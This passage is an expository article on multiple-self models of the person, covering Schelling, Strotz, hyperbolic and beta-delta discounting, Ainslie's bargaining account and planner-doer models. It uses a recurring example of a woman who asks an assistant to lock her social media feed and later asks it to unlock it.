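# Multiple-self models of the person and whose preferences count

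## Why one person might hold more than one set of preferences

Multiple-self models describe one person as several preference-holders. A preference-holder is anything whose preferences somebody has to count, whether a whole person, a person at one time, or a part of a person. Economists have used such models since the 1950s to explain why people pay to restrict their own later choices. Philosophers arrived at them much earlier by studying inner conflict and weakness of will, and some psychotherapists treat a patient as a collection of parts. These writers differ a good deal in how literally they take the word "self".

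The disagreement matters in practice when somebody has to act for a person who wants conflicting things. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant at 9 p.m. to lock her social media feed until morning, then orders it at 11.30 p.m. to unlock the feed. No emergency has come up, she is sober, and she remembers her earlier request. The assistant must decide whether the earlier or the later self's request should stand.

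When a person makes a request and later asks for the opposite, one view is that both requests are hers and the later cancels the earlier. American law leans this way. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, pointed out that a guest cannot legally bind a weight-loss resort to hold her once she asks to leave. She also cannot make an enforceable promise to herself, because the person owed a promise can always waive it, and she is that person. But someone who has promised to keep a friend from driving home drunk usually feels bound by the friend's sober request, because the sober friend will want an explanation the next day.

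Welfare economists have proposed general rules for such cases, and Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) review the main ones in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*. If the present self always governs, the woman opens the feed. If the first self to express a preference governs, she keeps it closed, though economists tend to accept that rule only when the first self is also the far-sighted one. A majority vote among her selves requires counting them, and nobody knows how many selves she has in an evening or why each should get one vote. Giving authority to her "fully rational" self requires knowing which one that is. Mitrouchev and Buonomo found all these rules arbitrary without some further standard.

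### Preferences, agents and parts

A preference ranks one option above another. The woman prefers a locked feed to an open one if she would choose the locked one when offered both. Her rankings are consistent if they are complete (between any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C). Economists usually expect more. Schelling's marks of rational choice include that an irrelevant extra option should not change the ranking and that the ranking should stay the same over short periods, which is the only condition the woman fails.

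A utility function represents a ranking by giving preferred options higher numbers. Let L be a feed that stays locked until morning and O a feed that opens at 11.30. At nine o'clock, u(L) > u(O), but by 11.30, u(O) > u(L). No single function u satisfies both inequalities, so anyone who wants to keep the mathematics has to give something up. They can use one function for nine o'clock and another for 11.30, which amounts to admitting two preference-holders. They can treat opening the feed while craving it as a different option from opening it while calm, which removes the contradiction and perhaps the problem too. Or they can call one of the two rankings a mistake.

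A person may also have no settled ranking at all on some matters. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, the social theorist Jon Elster described an experiment in which people said whether they would buy various goods at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, people with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Elster concluded that the procedure revealed no preference because the participants had none. So a person whose choices conflict may have two sets of preferences, one set and a lapse, or attitudes too loose to count as preferences.

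In this literature, an agent is something that has beliefs and desires and acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Kaj Sotala's *Sequence introduction*, a 2019 essay on models of the mind, calls the view of a human being as an agent a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that works until some hidden detail affects the result. The person is the whole human being, with one body, one bank account and one legal identity. A part of a person is anything less than the whole, such as an hour of her life, a drive, a brain system or a role she plays. Parts can influence what someone does without being agents. Hunger, for example, changes behaviour but has no beliefs. The philosopher Luke Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, distinguishes the personas that emerge from mental processes from the underlying substrate, and holds that several personas may conflict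 while the substrate stays one.

### Three ways in which a self may be plural

A person may have different selves at different times. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling (1980) recalls that as a boy he wanted to toughen himself for Antarctic exploration, so he went to bed with one blanket too few. He was warm when he decided this. During the night he woke up cold, cursed the warm boy who had made the decision, and resolved to put the blanket back the next night, but at bedtime the warm boy decided again. Writers on the subject call such a sequence successive selves, and a change in how someone ranks their options caused only by the passage of time is a preference reversal.

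Most changes of mind over a day involve no such conflict. People want different food at breakfast and at dinner, for example. Schelling illustrated the difference with two hotel guests who both know they will want to watch a film on television that night. The ordinary guest makes sure the room has a television, while the other asks for a room without one and would pay extra for it. The test is whether the person wants, beforehand, to act on the later preference, and the woman with the feed plainly does not want to at nine o'clock.

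A person may also have more than one self at the same time. Mitrouchev and Buonomo treat the selves of economics as successive, but they allow that one part of a person may urge her towards a cake while another part holds her back. The woman might still be scrolling as she types her nine o'clock request. Simultaneous selves could in principle strike a bargain, such as ten more minutes of scrolling before the lock. Schelling observed that successive selves find this much harder, because they are never present at the same time and have no mediator.

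Finally, a person may judge an episode differently while living through it than afterwards. Schelling's wife had their first child after two hours on sodium pentothal, and someone remarked to him that the drug does not make labour hurt less but keeps the mother from remembering the pain. He found it strange that the prospect of pain no longer frightened him once he knew he would not remember it. This kind of conflict is about how good or bad the episode was, and it can arise without anyone reversing a choice. The woman may enjoy her hour of scrolling and consider it wasted at breakfast, and it is not obvious that her later judgement is the better one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Mitrouchev and Buonomo quote, suspects that what people do on impulse is sometimes among the best experiences of their lives, even when they regret it.

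### How the idea developed

The oldest well-known argument that a person has distinct parts is in Plato's *Republic*. Plato argued that the same thing cannot do opposite things in the same respect at the same time. A thirsty man may be drawn to drink and yet refuse, so what draws him must be distinct from what refuses. Plato divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, and in the *Phaedrus* he pictured it as a chariot with one obedient horse and one unruly one. The argument depends on its first premise, but one undivided person can surely have reasons both for and against drinking, much as a single judge can feel the force of both sides' cases.

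In the eighteenth century, David Hume attacked the unity of the self on different grounds. When he looked inward, he found particular perceptions of heat, pain, love or hatred, but never a self that had them. He concluded that a person is a bundle of perceptions. This implies that preferences have no single owner, which is easy to confuse with the claim that they have several.

In economics, the idea grew out of work on thrift and temptation. Alfred Marshall noticed that poor households bought coal and alcohol in small, expensive quantities when they could have kept a cheaper stock at home. According to the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, Robert Strotz was the first to trace such behaviour, in 1956, to the way people discount delayed rewards, which forces them to deal strategically with changes of preference they can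 foresee. Economists were slow to adopt his explanation.

*Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (Schelling, 1978) describes a smoker who behaves like two people, one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco. The tobacco lover has the advantage, because he only has to be in control occasionally to ruin the other's plan. In 1980, Schelling described a smoker who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal and within three hours is out on the street looking for an open shop. Schelling wrote that such people behave "as if" they were two, but by 1982 he had begun to wonder whether there was any reason to rule out that they literally are.

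In the mid-1980s, Elster's collection *The Multiple Self* brought together philosophers, psychologists and economists to examine whether self-deception and weakness of will require a divided self, and whether tools made for conflict between people also apply to conflict within one person. Around the same time, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, asked in *One Self or Many?* why people feel so sure they have a central self if there is none. In the magazine article *First Person Plural*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2008) asked whether one self can bind another, and whether employers and policymakers should intervene in the conflict between them.

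### Four questions to put to any supposed self

In these writings, "self" can mean anything from a passing urge to something nearly a person. Four questions help sort the cases: whether a self has stable goals, whether it has information the other selves lack, whether it acts strategically towards them, and whether its gains and losses matter in their own right.

Stability is the least demanding criterion. The warm boy wanted the same thing every bedtime, and if the woman asks for the lock each evening and for its removal each night, both patterns are stable enough to name, though a single outburst would not be. But stability doesn't determine which side deserves support. Schelling contrasted the heart patient who breaks his diet in a midnight binge with people who starve themselves out of vanity and occasionally give up and eat a good meal in good company. All of these dieters have steady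 resolutions, but many onlookers would side with the resolution only in the patient's case.

Evidence of a division would be stronger if one part of a person had information that the other parts lacked. In *The divided self*, Lock (1988) describes a man who has devoted years to a religious sect and then sees overwhelming proof that its leader is a fraud. Part of him takes in the proof and, because of it, makes sure that the rest of him goes on believing. Oddly, on this account, the better-informed part does not direct his conscious actions. Elster doubts this whole account. Showing that a hidden belief persists would require showing that it guides behaviour, for example that a husband who has repressed his suspicion of an affair still avoids the street where he might see his wife. Elster knows of no demonstration that this happens, and his hunch is that it does not.

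Nothing is hidden in that way from the woman with the feed. At 11.30 she remembers what she asked at nine. At most, she now knows how strong the pull is, which she could only guess earlier. If she had learned a new fact, such as that a relative had posted news from a hospital, her reversal would be an ordinary change of mind and would need no second self to explain it.

Most of the evidence suggests that only one self acts strategically. Schelling reports Elster's proposal that typically only one self plans ahead and sets traps, while its rival, when in control, attends only to the current episode. Elster even used this asymmetry to identify the authentic self. But Schelling had also seen the wayward self find ingenious ways around the other's precautions, and addicts' families have probably seen the same. The woman was acting strategically when she asked for the lock at nine but not when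 she demanded its removal at 11.30, though that demand would begin to look strategic if she had spent the afternoon installing a second app that the assistant does not control.

Whether a self's gains and losses matter in their own right is a moral question. A dentist who hurts a patient for ten minutes to spare her a month of toothache seems to have done her no wrong, because the same person gets the pain and the relief. If the patient in the chair counts separately, she has suffered for someone else's benefit. Schelling considered a harsher case from a film of *Moby Dick*, in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down, against his pleas, while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Schelling at first thought the case was easy, since in Ahab's place he would be grateful afterwards. Then he saw that the man feeling grateful would no longer be in agony. He decided that he could no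 more weigh the hour of agony against the life it saved than he could weigh one man's pain against another man's life, and that he was simply taking the side of the Ahab who wanted to live. He also discussed patients who beg at night to die and are relieved by day to be alive. He suggested that it may be a mistake to look for the authentic self, because both may be authentic, in which case the problem is how to be fair to both.

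Some economists assume that each self has its own gains and losses. Rasmusen (2012) divides one person into three selves across time and assumes that the person cannot borrow against future income. Suppressing a vice and moving some money from a later self to the present one in compensation then produces a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one self gains and none loses. *Personhood and the “multiple self” view*, a critique of the philosopher David Velleman and the psychologist Stanley Klein, argues that the reasons for believing in multiple selves are not good enough. In any case, one can care about the woman's discomfort at 11.30 simply because it is hers, without supposing that it belongs to a second person.

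### Why a good prediction does not establish a self

Suppose the assistant keeps a record for a month and finds that the woman always ranks the lock above the open feed before ten o'clock and always ranks the open feed above the lock after ten. A model with an "evening self" and a "night self" would predict her requests without error, even though neither self passes all four tests. The evening self has stable goals and acts strategically, but it has no secret information, and whether it has interests apart from the woman's is the point in dispute. The night self does worse because it makes no plans. The predictions are accurate because they require only a rule for when her ranking flips.

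Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain* describes an even plainer case, a robot built from a few simple sensing and moving modules. The robot follows walls in a way that looks purposeful, although its builders gave it no goals and no capacity for strategy.

Similar caution applies to the economists' own models. According to Embrey's survey, *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (2019), a dual-self model differs from the standard one by adding several decision criteria that may conflict, and a criterion is much less than a self. Grayot, in *From selves to systems* (2019), found multiple-agent models ambiguous about what their "selves" and "systems" mean and what sort of thing they are supposed to be, and warned that this ambiguity can damage scientific understanding. The number of selves is also open to doubt. On his website Picoeconomics, Ainslie treats a person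 as a population of competing interests, each learned because it obtained some reward, and regards two-part theories as only a rough correction to the picture of a single consistent chooser. If he is right, a model with an evening self and a night self may fit the woman's behaviour over the month perfectly and still be wrong about how many interests she has.

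## Selves that follow one another: discounting and bargaining over time

The woman with the feed learns nothing between nine o'clock and 11.30 that would justify changing her mind. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that people can abandon a plan even when everything turns out as they expected. This can happen whenever people give less weight to more distant pleasures, unless the weight falls with delay in one particular pattern.

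Economists call this loss of weight "discounting". Strotz distinguished it from caring about a particular date. If he looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, the champagne matters as much to him in March as in August. If he cares less about it in March only because September is a long way off, its weight will grow as September approaches, and his plans may change.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

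Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each extra day of delay. A reward of size A that is D days away is worth V = A × δ^D, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Consider a choice between 50 units on one day and 100 units two days later. When the smaller reward is D days away, the two are worth 50 × δ^D and 100 × δ^(D+2). The larger reward is worth 2δ² times as much as the smaller one, however large D is. Someone with δ = 0.8 values the larger reward 1.28 times as highly, whether the choice is a year away or immediate. Someone more impatient, with δ = 0.6, values it only 0.72 times as highly, so she always prefers the 50 and doesn't change her mind as the rewards get closer.

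Strotz proved that only exponential discounting guarantees that a person's later preferences will agree with her earlier ones. On Monday, she compares Tuesday with Wednesday using her weights for delays of one and two days. On Tuesday, she compares the same two days using her weights for delays of zero and one. The two comparisons are sure to agree only if her weights shrink by the same proportion with each extra day of delay.

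People probably don't discount at one constant rate over both days and years. Crawford (2015), in *Present-Bias and Time-Inconsistency I*, observes that many people seem to prefer a pleasure today to the same pleasure tomorrow by at least 1%. A constant rate of 1% a day would make 100 units of pleasure a year from now worth only 2.6 units today.

Hyperbolic discounting avoids this difficulty because value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. The present value of an amount A after a delay D is V = A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. With k = 1 per day, 50 units now are worth 50 and 100 units in two days are worth 33.3, so the person takes the smaller reward. One day before the smaller reward is due, the two are worth 50/2 and 100/4, which is 25 each. Any earlier than that, the larger reward is worth more. Ten days before the smaller reward is due, for example, the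 larger is worth 7.7 and the smaller 4.5. So this person sincerely plans to wait, but takes the 50 when it comes due.

The same pattern can show up over years. In a review of Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will*, the philosopher Scott-Kakures quotes a demonstration that Ainslie gives to audiences. More than half usually say they would rather have a cheque for $100 now than one for $200 in three years. When he delays both cheques by six years, virtually everyone picks the $200.

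### Present bias, and knowing that one has it

Most behavioural economists use a simpler formula, which David Laibson adapted in the 1990s from an older model of how generations provide for each other. In this beta-delta model, a reward available now has its full value A, and a reward D days away is worth β × δ^D × A. When β is below 1, every delayed reward is reduced by the same extra proportion, which economists call present bias. With β = 0.4 and δ = 1, a person prefers 50 units now to 100 units in two days, because the delayed reward is worth only 40. A day earlier, the same person prefers the larger reward, which is worth 40 while the smaller one is worth 20. Under this formula, the ranking flips only when the smaller reward becomes immediate, so the person's choices between future rewards are consistent.

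What she then does depends on whether she sees the reversal coming. Suppose she has a chore that she must finish within four days, and that it gets more unpleasant the longer she leaves it. It costs her 6 units of effort on day 1, 9 on day 2, 14 on day 3 and 21 on day 4. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, so that she counts later effort at half its size and ignores effort that is behind her. Her four successive selves then see the costs like this:

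| Chore done on | Cost seen on day 1 | Cost seen on day 2 | Cost seen on day 3 | Cost seen on day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 3 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| Day 4 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 21 |

A naive chooser expects her later selves to carry out her plan. On day 1 she decides to do the chore tomorrow, because its discounted burden of 4.5 is less than the 6 she would bear today. She puts it off again on day 2 (7 against 9) and on day 3 (10.5 against 14), so she does it on day 4, when the burden is 21. A sophisticated chooser works backwards. She knows that she would put the chore off on day 3, so on day 2 her only alternative to doing it immediately is doing it on day 4. Since 9 is less than 10.5, she does it on day 2. On day 1 she foresees this, so she waits until day 2.

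Strotz described both characters, though he called the naive one a "spendthrift". He thought that people who foresee their reversals can choose the best plan that they will actually stick to, as the sophisticated chooser does with her chore. They can also use a commitment device, which restricts or penalises their later choices. Strotz took his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner. He was surprised that people don't bind themselves more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know what she will need next year has good reason not to restrict her choices.

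Foresight does not always change behaviour. In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, Shefrin (2025) describes a case, first worked out by Robert Pollak in 1968, in which the pleasure of spending grows with the logarithm of the amount. Naive and sophisticated people then spend their savings at exactly the same rate, so an observer who saw only the spending could not tell whether a person foresaw how her later selves would choose.

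### How successive selves might bargain

The sophisticated chooser takes her later selves as given and can only bind them or plan around them. Ainslie objects that people sometimes resist an immediate temptation even when nothing is stopping them from giving in. His explanation starts from the fact that most temptations recur.

Suppose the choice between 50 units now and 100 units two days later comes up every three days, and k is again 1 per day. If the person considers only today's choice, the smaller reward is worth 16.7 units more. Seen from today, the larger reward is worth more in the choice three days from now, by 16.7 to 12.5, and in every later choice by a few units. If the person must decide today whether to take the smaller or the larger reward every time, these later advantages add up. Over five choices, the smaller rewards are still worth more in total, by 78.5 to 76.1. Over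 six, the larger rewards are worth barely more, by 81.7 to 81.6, and over seven they are clearly worth more, by 86.4 to 84.2. Ainslie calls this effect bundling. In experiments, both students and rats have become more patient when they chose several rewards at once.

Under exponential discounting, bundling choices doesn't change which reward a person prefers. Delaying a pair of rewards reduces the present value of both by the same proportion, so adding later pairs raises both totals proportionally. With δ = 0.6, the smaller reward in today's choice has a present value of 50 and the larger one 36. Over a series of six such choices, the totals are 63.8 and 45.9, which is the same ratio.

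Bundling works in the beta-delta model if δ is close to 1. With β = 0.4 and δ = 1, bundling two choices is enough, since the larger rewards are worth 80 in total and the smaller ones 70. Ainslie concedes this, but replies that setting δ so close to 1 assumes the patience that a theory of self-control ought to explain. He compares two people who both discount steeply, so that a reward of 10 is worth only 1 to them ten time units in advance. If four such rewards arrive ten units apart, the series as a whole, valued ten units before the first reward, is worth 1.11 to the exponential discounter and 2.15 to the hyperbolic one. His point about where patience comes from is fair, but since bundling can also work in the beta-delta model, finding a bundling effect does not settle which of the two formulas is right.

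Besides always giving in or always waiting, the person can take the 50 today and resolve to wait every time after that. Over seven choices, this plan is worth 103.1 to her, against 86.4 for waiting every time. Each time the choice comes up, making an exception is therefore worth more to her than following the rule, as long as she believes she will make only this one.

Ainslie answers that she has grounds to doubt it, because her choice today is evidence of how she will choose in three days, when she will face the same temptation with the same excuse. He illustrates this with a thought experiment by John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that whatever she does now, she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow. Resisting then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today regardless, this one cigarette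 seems harmless. Abstaining is worth the effort only if whether she will smoke in future is still undecided and she takes today's choice as a sign of it.

The successive selves are then in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each self would like to defect by taking the smaller reward of 50 while all the later selves wait, but if every self does this, each gets less than if they had all waited. Two people who play repeatedly can keep each other cooperating by threatening to retaliate. A later self has no reason to punish an earlier one, but Ainslie argues that it doesn't need to, because if today's self defects, later selves lose confidence that the others will wait, and with it their own reason to wait.

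Suppose that from the next choice on, the person will either always wait or always give in. With seven choices in the series, waiting today is worthwhile only if giving in would lower her chance of always waiting by more than 88 percentage points. With thirty choices, a drop of 41 points is enough. She must therefore learn a great deal about herself from one choice, which is more plausible for someone in her first week without cigarettes than for someone in her tenth year.

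In Ainslie's account, a personal rule such as "no drinking" or "no feed after nine" is a truce among these selves. It holds best when it is clear whether the rule has been broken. Ainslie uses this to explain why about half of alcoholics quit, while only about 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off for long. Drinkers can stop completely, but dieters have to eat something and can always argue about how much. But dieters also get hungry, so the comparison is weak evidence for his theory.

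A single lapse can break the truce, because it is evidence that the rule no longer holds. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, cites an experiment that gave alcoholic volunteers either alcoholic punch or a placebo that tasted the same. Volunteers who believed they had drunk alcohol craved more of it, but the alcohol itself did not increase craving. This fits the idea that a lapse does harm through what people conclude from it. But people who believe they have had a drink may also crave another simply because they expect to.

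If Ainslie is right, an assistant that locks the woman's feed every night gives her a quiet evening but no evidence about her self-control. Like the angel, the lock makes her later behaviour independent of what she does tonight.

### Deciding between successive selves

The theory so far doesn't determine which self ought to get its way. Strotz thought that consumer sovereignty, the principle that people should decide for themselves what to consume, has no meaning here, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared these individuals to brothers who share an estate. The eldest divides up each year's income, and everyone knows that he will die within the year and the next brother will take over, so an outsider who wants to respect the family's wishes has no single person to ask.

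One answer is to let the present self decide. In the case of the chore, the self on day 1 wants it done on day 2, but the present self on day 2 wants it done on day 3. This criterion therefore also needs a rule on whether a present self may bind later ones. If it may, the first self rules all the others, and Strotz asked whether a man should then be free to sell himself into bondage for some immediate pleasure. If later selves cannot be bound, a naive person does the chore on day 4, which even her day-1 self considers the worst outcome.

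Another answer is to take the long-run view, ignoring β and counting effort equally whenever it occurs. The person should then do the chore on day 1, when it takes the least effort. Strotz made a similar practical proposal. He would trust a Mr Smith in the 1950s to weigh his interests in 1960 against those in 1970, and would let him commit himself as long as the commitment did not start for a couple of years.

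It is hard to say what the long-run view is. In the beta-delta model, it is whatever remains once β is removed. But a hyperbolic discounter becomes more patient the further ahead she looks, without limit. With k = 1 per day, she would wait a hundred extra days to get 51 units instead of 50 if she chose about fourteen years in advance, and that choice hardly reflects her considered opinion about how to live.

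An economist who removes a bias must first decide what counts as one. Crawford describes a study of 13 people addicted to heroin who were taking the substitute drug buprenorphine. They would pay $75 for an extra dose that day if the researchers asked just before their regular dose was due, but only $35 for an extra dose five days later if the researchers asked just after they had taken the regular one. Crawford says $35 is probably their true valuation, but reminds his audience that it was economists who defined "bias".

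The most cautious criterion counts a change as an improvement only if every self accepts it. In the table, all four selves would rather have the chore done on day 1 than on day 4. Moving it from day 3 to day 1 suits the first three selves and makes no difference to the fourth, so the criterion rules out days 3 and 4. Days 1 and 2 remain, because the day-1 self prefers day 2 and the day-2 self prefers day 1. Shefrin reports more generally that when a hyperbolic discounter settles on the best plan she will actually stick to, there is another plan that all her selves would prefer.

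This criterion doesn't help the assistant with a single evening, because the woman at nine and the woman at 11.30 want opposite things, but it may help with a standing rule. At 11.30, the assistant could ask whether she would rather have the feed locked every night, including tonight, or open every night. In the example with 50 and 100 units, someone facing a long series of choices would accept the rule even at the moment of temptation. If the woman also prefers every night locked, then the selves that want the feed open tonight and those that want it locked agree on the rule. She will still want an exception for tonight, but that is different from wanting the feed open every night.

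### Objections to the bargaining account

A reversal does not prove that a person discounts hyperbolically or has successive selves. Gul and Pesendorfer explain reversals using preferences that stay consistent over time. In their theory, an available temptation is a burden even to someone who resists it. On this view, the woman asks for the lock at nine to spare herself an evening of resisting, and her preferences have not changed when she gives in at 11.30. Ainslie replies that resisting a temptation can take little effort. Orthodox Jewish smokers, for example, report that they find it easy not to smoke on the Sabbath, though they smoke on other days. His reply counts against the idea that resisting is always a burden, but a single self with stable preferences and a firm rule would also find it easy not to smoke on the Sabbath.

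Other researchers attribute reversals to appetite or emotion, which makes people care more about what is within reach. In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) answers that people also reverse their choices when even the sooner reward is months away, and that they put off dull paperwork without any strong feeling. Appetite and emotion therefore cannot explain every reversal, though they may still explain many of the most harmful ones.

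Uncertainty is harder to rule out. Suppose someone believes any promised reward has a 40% chance of arriving, whereas a reward on the table is certain. She will value 50 units now at 50 and 100 units in two days at 40, exactly as if β were 0.4, and she will reverse her ranking when the 50 units appear. But she has one constant set of preferences, and her ranking changes because she has learned that the 50 units came. Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, argues that Ainslie gives discounting too much weight. He points out that animals seldom face choices between options that differ only in timing, and that humans have learned to turn uncertainty into problems they can solve.

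The evidence on adults is also mixed. Ainslie himself reports that in studies of individual differences, exponential curves fit the financial choices of about half of adults better than hyperbolic curves do. He presumes that these people discounted hyperbolically as children and later learned to compensate. That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test on adults, because he can count both consistent and inconsistent choices in its favour.

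Schelling's point that successive selves never meet also raises doubt about whether a momentary self can bargain with anyone. Ainslie compares the truce between selves to the way countries avoid using nuclear weapons. No authority enforces this restraint, which survives because each country expects that one use would lead to others. But governments last long enough to suffer the consequences, whereas a momentary self can lose only its present expectations. So "bargaining" is largely a metaphor for one person making forecasts about herself.

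The philosopher Michael Bratman doubts that such forecasts can give a person a reason to act. As Scott-Kakures explains the objection, having abstained yesterday may help someone predict that she will abstain today, but it is not obviously a reason to abstain. She seems to be observing herself when she should be deciding. The economists Bénabou and Tirole offer a partial answer in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). In their model, people remember their past motives poorly and have to infer from their actions how much temptation they can withstand. Each act of restraint then gives a person information about whether restraint is worth attempting. This explains why she would care about her record, but it requires only a poor memory, not multiple selves.

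Personal rules can also do harm. If every choice is a test case, someone may keep a rule long after it has stopped serving her because she is afraid of what an exception would reveal. Ainslie treats this as a prediction of his theory. In *Willpower with and without effort*, he describes a student who tries to speak up in class and loses her nerve. She may see this as a bad sign for her courage in general and protect the rest of it by deciding that she can't talk in class, so that a defence against impulses ends up limiting her life.

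According to Scott-Kakures, Ainslie also counts workaholism and miserliness as temporary preferences, though they can last for years. This makes it harder to defend always siding with a person's long-run view. A miser who refuses himself a holiday he would enjoy is thinking about the distant future and following his rule. His impulse to book the trip looks like present bias, but it may be a better guide to what is good for him.

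## Selves that act at the same time: planner, doer and dual-process models

Strotz's selves take turns, and each does what it likes while in charge. That makes it hard to describe a miser who longs to book a holiday but stops himself, because he has both motives at once. Several economists have therefore divided the person into parts that exist at the same time.

The economist Richard Thaler traces his interest in the subject to a dinner party he gave for fellow graduate students. In a lecture on the website of the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, he recalls that his guests quickly ate half a large bowl of cashews. He hid the bowl in the pantry, and everyone thanked him. As economists, they then wondered why they were happy to lose an option they could have turned down.

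### The planner and the doers

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1977) divided a person into one planner and a series of doers. Each doer controls one period and cares only about pleasure in that period. The planner wants to maximize the doers' total pleasure.

Suppose four handfuls of cashews have to last two evenings. The first handful on either evening gives 10 units of pleasure, the second 6, the third 3 and the fourth 1. Left alone, the first evening's doer eats all four, for a total of 20. Two handfuls on each evening would give 16 + 16 = 32.

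The planner can get there by imposing a rule, such as putting out only two handfuls. Or it can change the doer's incentives through guilt, which Thaler compares to a tax on each bite. To stop the doer after two handfuls, guilt has to take 3 units off each one, so that a third is no longer worth eating. The first evening then gives only 7 + 3 = 10, and the total is 26. Guilt is better than nothing here but worse than the rule. But rules are not always available and can be too rigid (a guest may turn up hungry), so Thaler expects people to use both.

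Shefrin and Thaler borrowed this structure from the economics of firms, where an owner depends on a manager with his own aims. The owner can forbid some decisions or change what the manager gains from them. Firms also keep accounts, which let the owner see where the money goes. Thaler thinks households do something similar when they label some of their money "rent" or "retirement" and won't spend it on anything else.

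The comparison breaks down because an owner wants profits for herself, whereas the planner has no pleasures apart from those of the doers. In the example, the rule takes 4 units from the first evening's doer and gives 16 to the second evening's. In the model, the total is what matters, which is easy to accept only if the same person bears the loss and receives the gain, as in the case of the dentist.

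The model makes testable predictions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Richard Thaler's Contributions to Behavioral Economics* (2017), points out that a compulsory pension should raise a person's total saving, because it saves money without requiring willpower. Someone without a self-control problem would save correspondingly less elsewhere. The Academy cites a 2014 study by Chetty and colleagues that supports the prediction. But inattention could explain the same result without a planner, because people who pay no attention to their pensions would also fail to adjust their other savings.

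### A patient self and a series of impulsive ones

Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, turned the planner and the doers into players in a game. A patient long-run self faces a new short-run self in each period. Both enjoy the same things in that period, but the short-run self ignores the future. The long-run self moves first and chooses how much self-control to exert. Exerting self-control changes what the short-run self will enjoy, but makes the period less pleasant for both. The short-run self then picks whatever it now likes best.

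In the simplest version, the cost of self-control is γ times the pleasure forgone, which is the difference in pleasure between the most enjoyable option available and the one taken. The long-run self can always predict the short-run self's response, so the game reduces to a single calculation. For someone whose pleasure grows with the logarithm of spending, the best share of wealth to save each period is δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)), where δ is the long-run self's patience. With δ = 0.9, she saves 90% if γ is 0, 82% if γ is 1, and 60% if γ is 5.

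She can avoid the effort of self-control by deciding in advance. Fudenberg and Levine imagine someone who visits a bank and then a nightclub. There is nothing to buy at the bank, so her short-run self has no pleasure to lose, and she withdraws only the cash she ought to spend and saves the full 90%. If someone hands her a small sum of unexpected cash in the nightclub, she spends all of it, but she would have saved most of it if it had arrived in her account.

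The woman with the feed is in a similar position. Requesting a lock at nine takes almost no self-control if she isn't scrolling at the time, because the lock removes only later pleasure. She needs self-control every minute to resist the feed at 11.30.

This doesn't yet distinguish the theory from beta-delta discounting. Fudenberg and Levine concede that beta-delta gives the same savings at the bank and, with a suitable β, the same response to unexpected cash. The two theories make different predictions about the chore that takes 6, 9, 14 or 21 units of effort on successive days. The sophisticated beta-delta chooser did it on day 2. In the dual-self model, doing the chore before day 4 takes the effort plus the self-control needed to start, which is γ times the effort, so the totals for the first three days are 6(1 + γ), 9(1 + γ) and 14(1 + γ). On day 4 she has no choice, so she needs no self-control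 and the total is 21. She therefore does the chore on day 1 if γ is below 2.5 and on day 4 if it is above, but never on day 2 or day 3.

Some readers objected to this prediction because people often put things off for a while and then do them. Fudenberg and Levine replied that real chores vary unpredictably in how unpleasant they are, and that their model produces moderate delays once it includes this variation. That is reasonable, but it makes the two theories harder to tell apart, because beta-delta can produce similar delays in the same conditions. The remaining difference is that beta-delta often allows several patterns of behaviour for the same person and task, including odd cycles, while the dual-self model usually allows one.

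Another difference arises when self-control gets harder the more of it a person uses. Fudenberg and Levine took this idea from an experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin, who asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With the desserts in front of them, 63% of those memorising seven digits chose cake, against 41% of those memorising two. When the experimenters showed only photographs, the figures were 45% and 42%. Perhaps remembering the longer number used up attention that people needed to resist the cake.

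If so, adding an option that nobody takes can change what a person chooses. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream, which are worth, say, 10, 7 and 2 to a diner's long-run self and give immediate pleasures of 0, 1 and 3. Suppose the effort of self-control reduces the value of each dish by the square of the immediate pleasure she forgoes by not choosing the most tempting dish available. When only broccoli and yogurt are available, broccoli is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and yogurt 7, so she eats broccoli. When ice cream is added, broccoli is worth 10 − 9 = 1, yogurt 7 − 4 = 3 and ice cream 2, so she switches to yogurt. A beta-delta chooser gives each dish a fixed value at the moment of choice, so adding ice cream could not make her switch from broccoli to yogurt.

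### One self with temptations

None of this obliges anyone to believe in two selves. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, turn their idea that resisting temptation is itself a burden into a formula for one person, who chooses a menu in the morning and eats from it at lunch. They give each dish x two numbers. The first, u(x), is how good the dish is for her if she has no alternative, and the second, v(x), is how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is then

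U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

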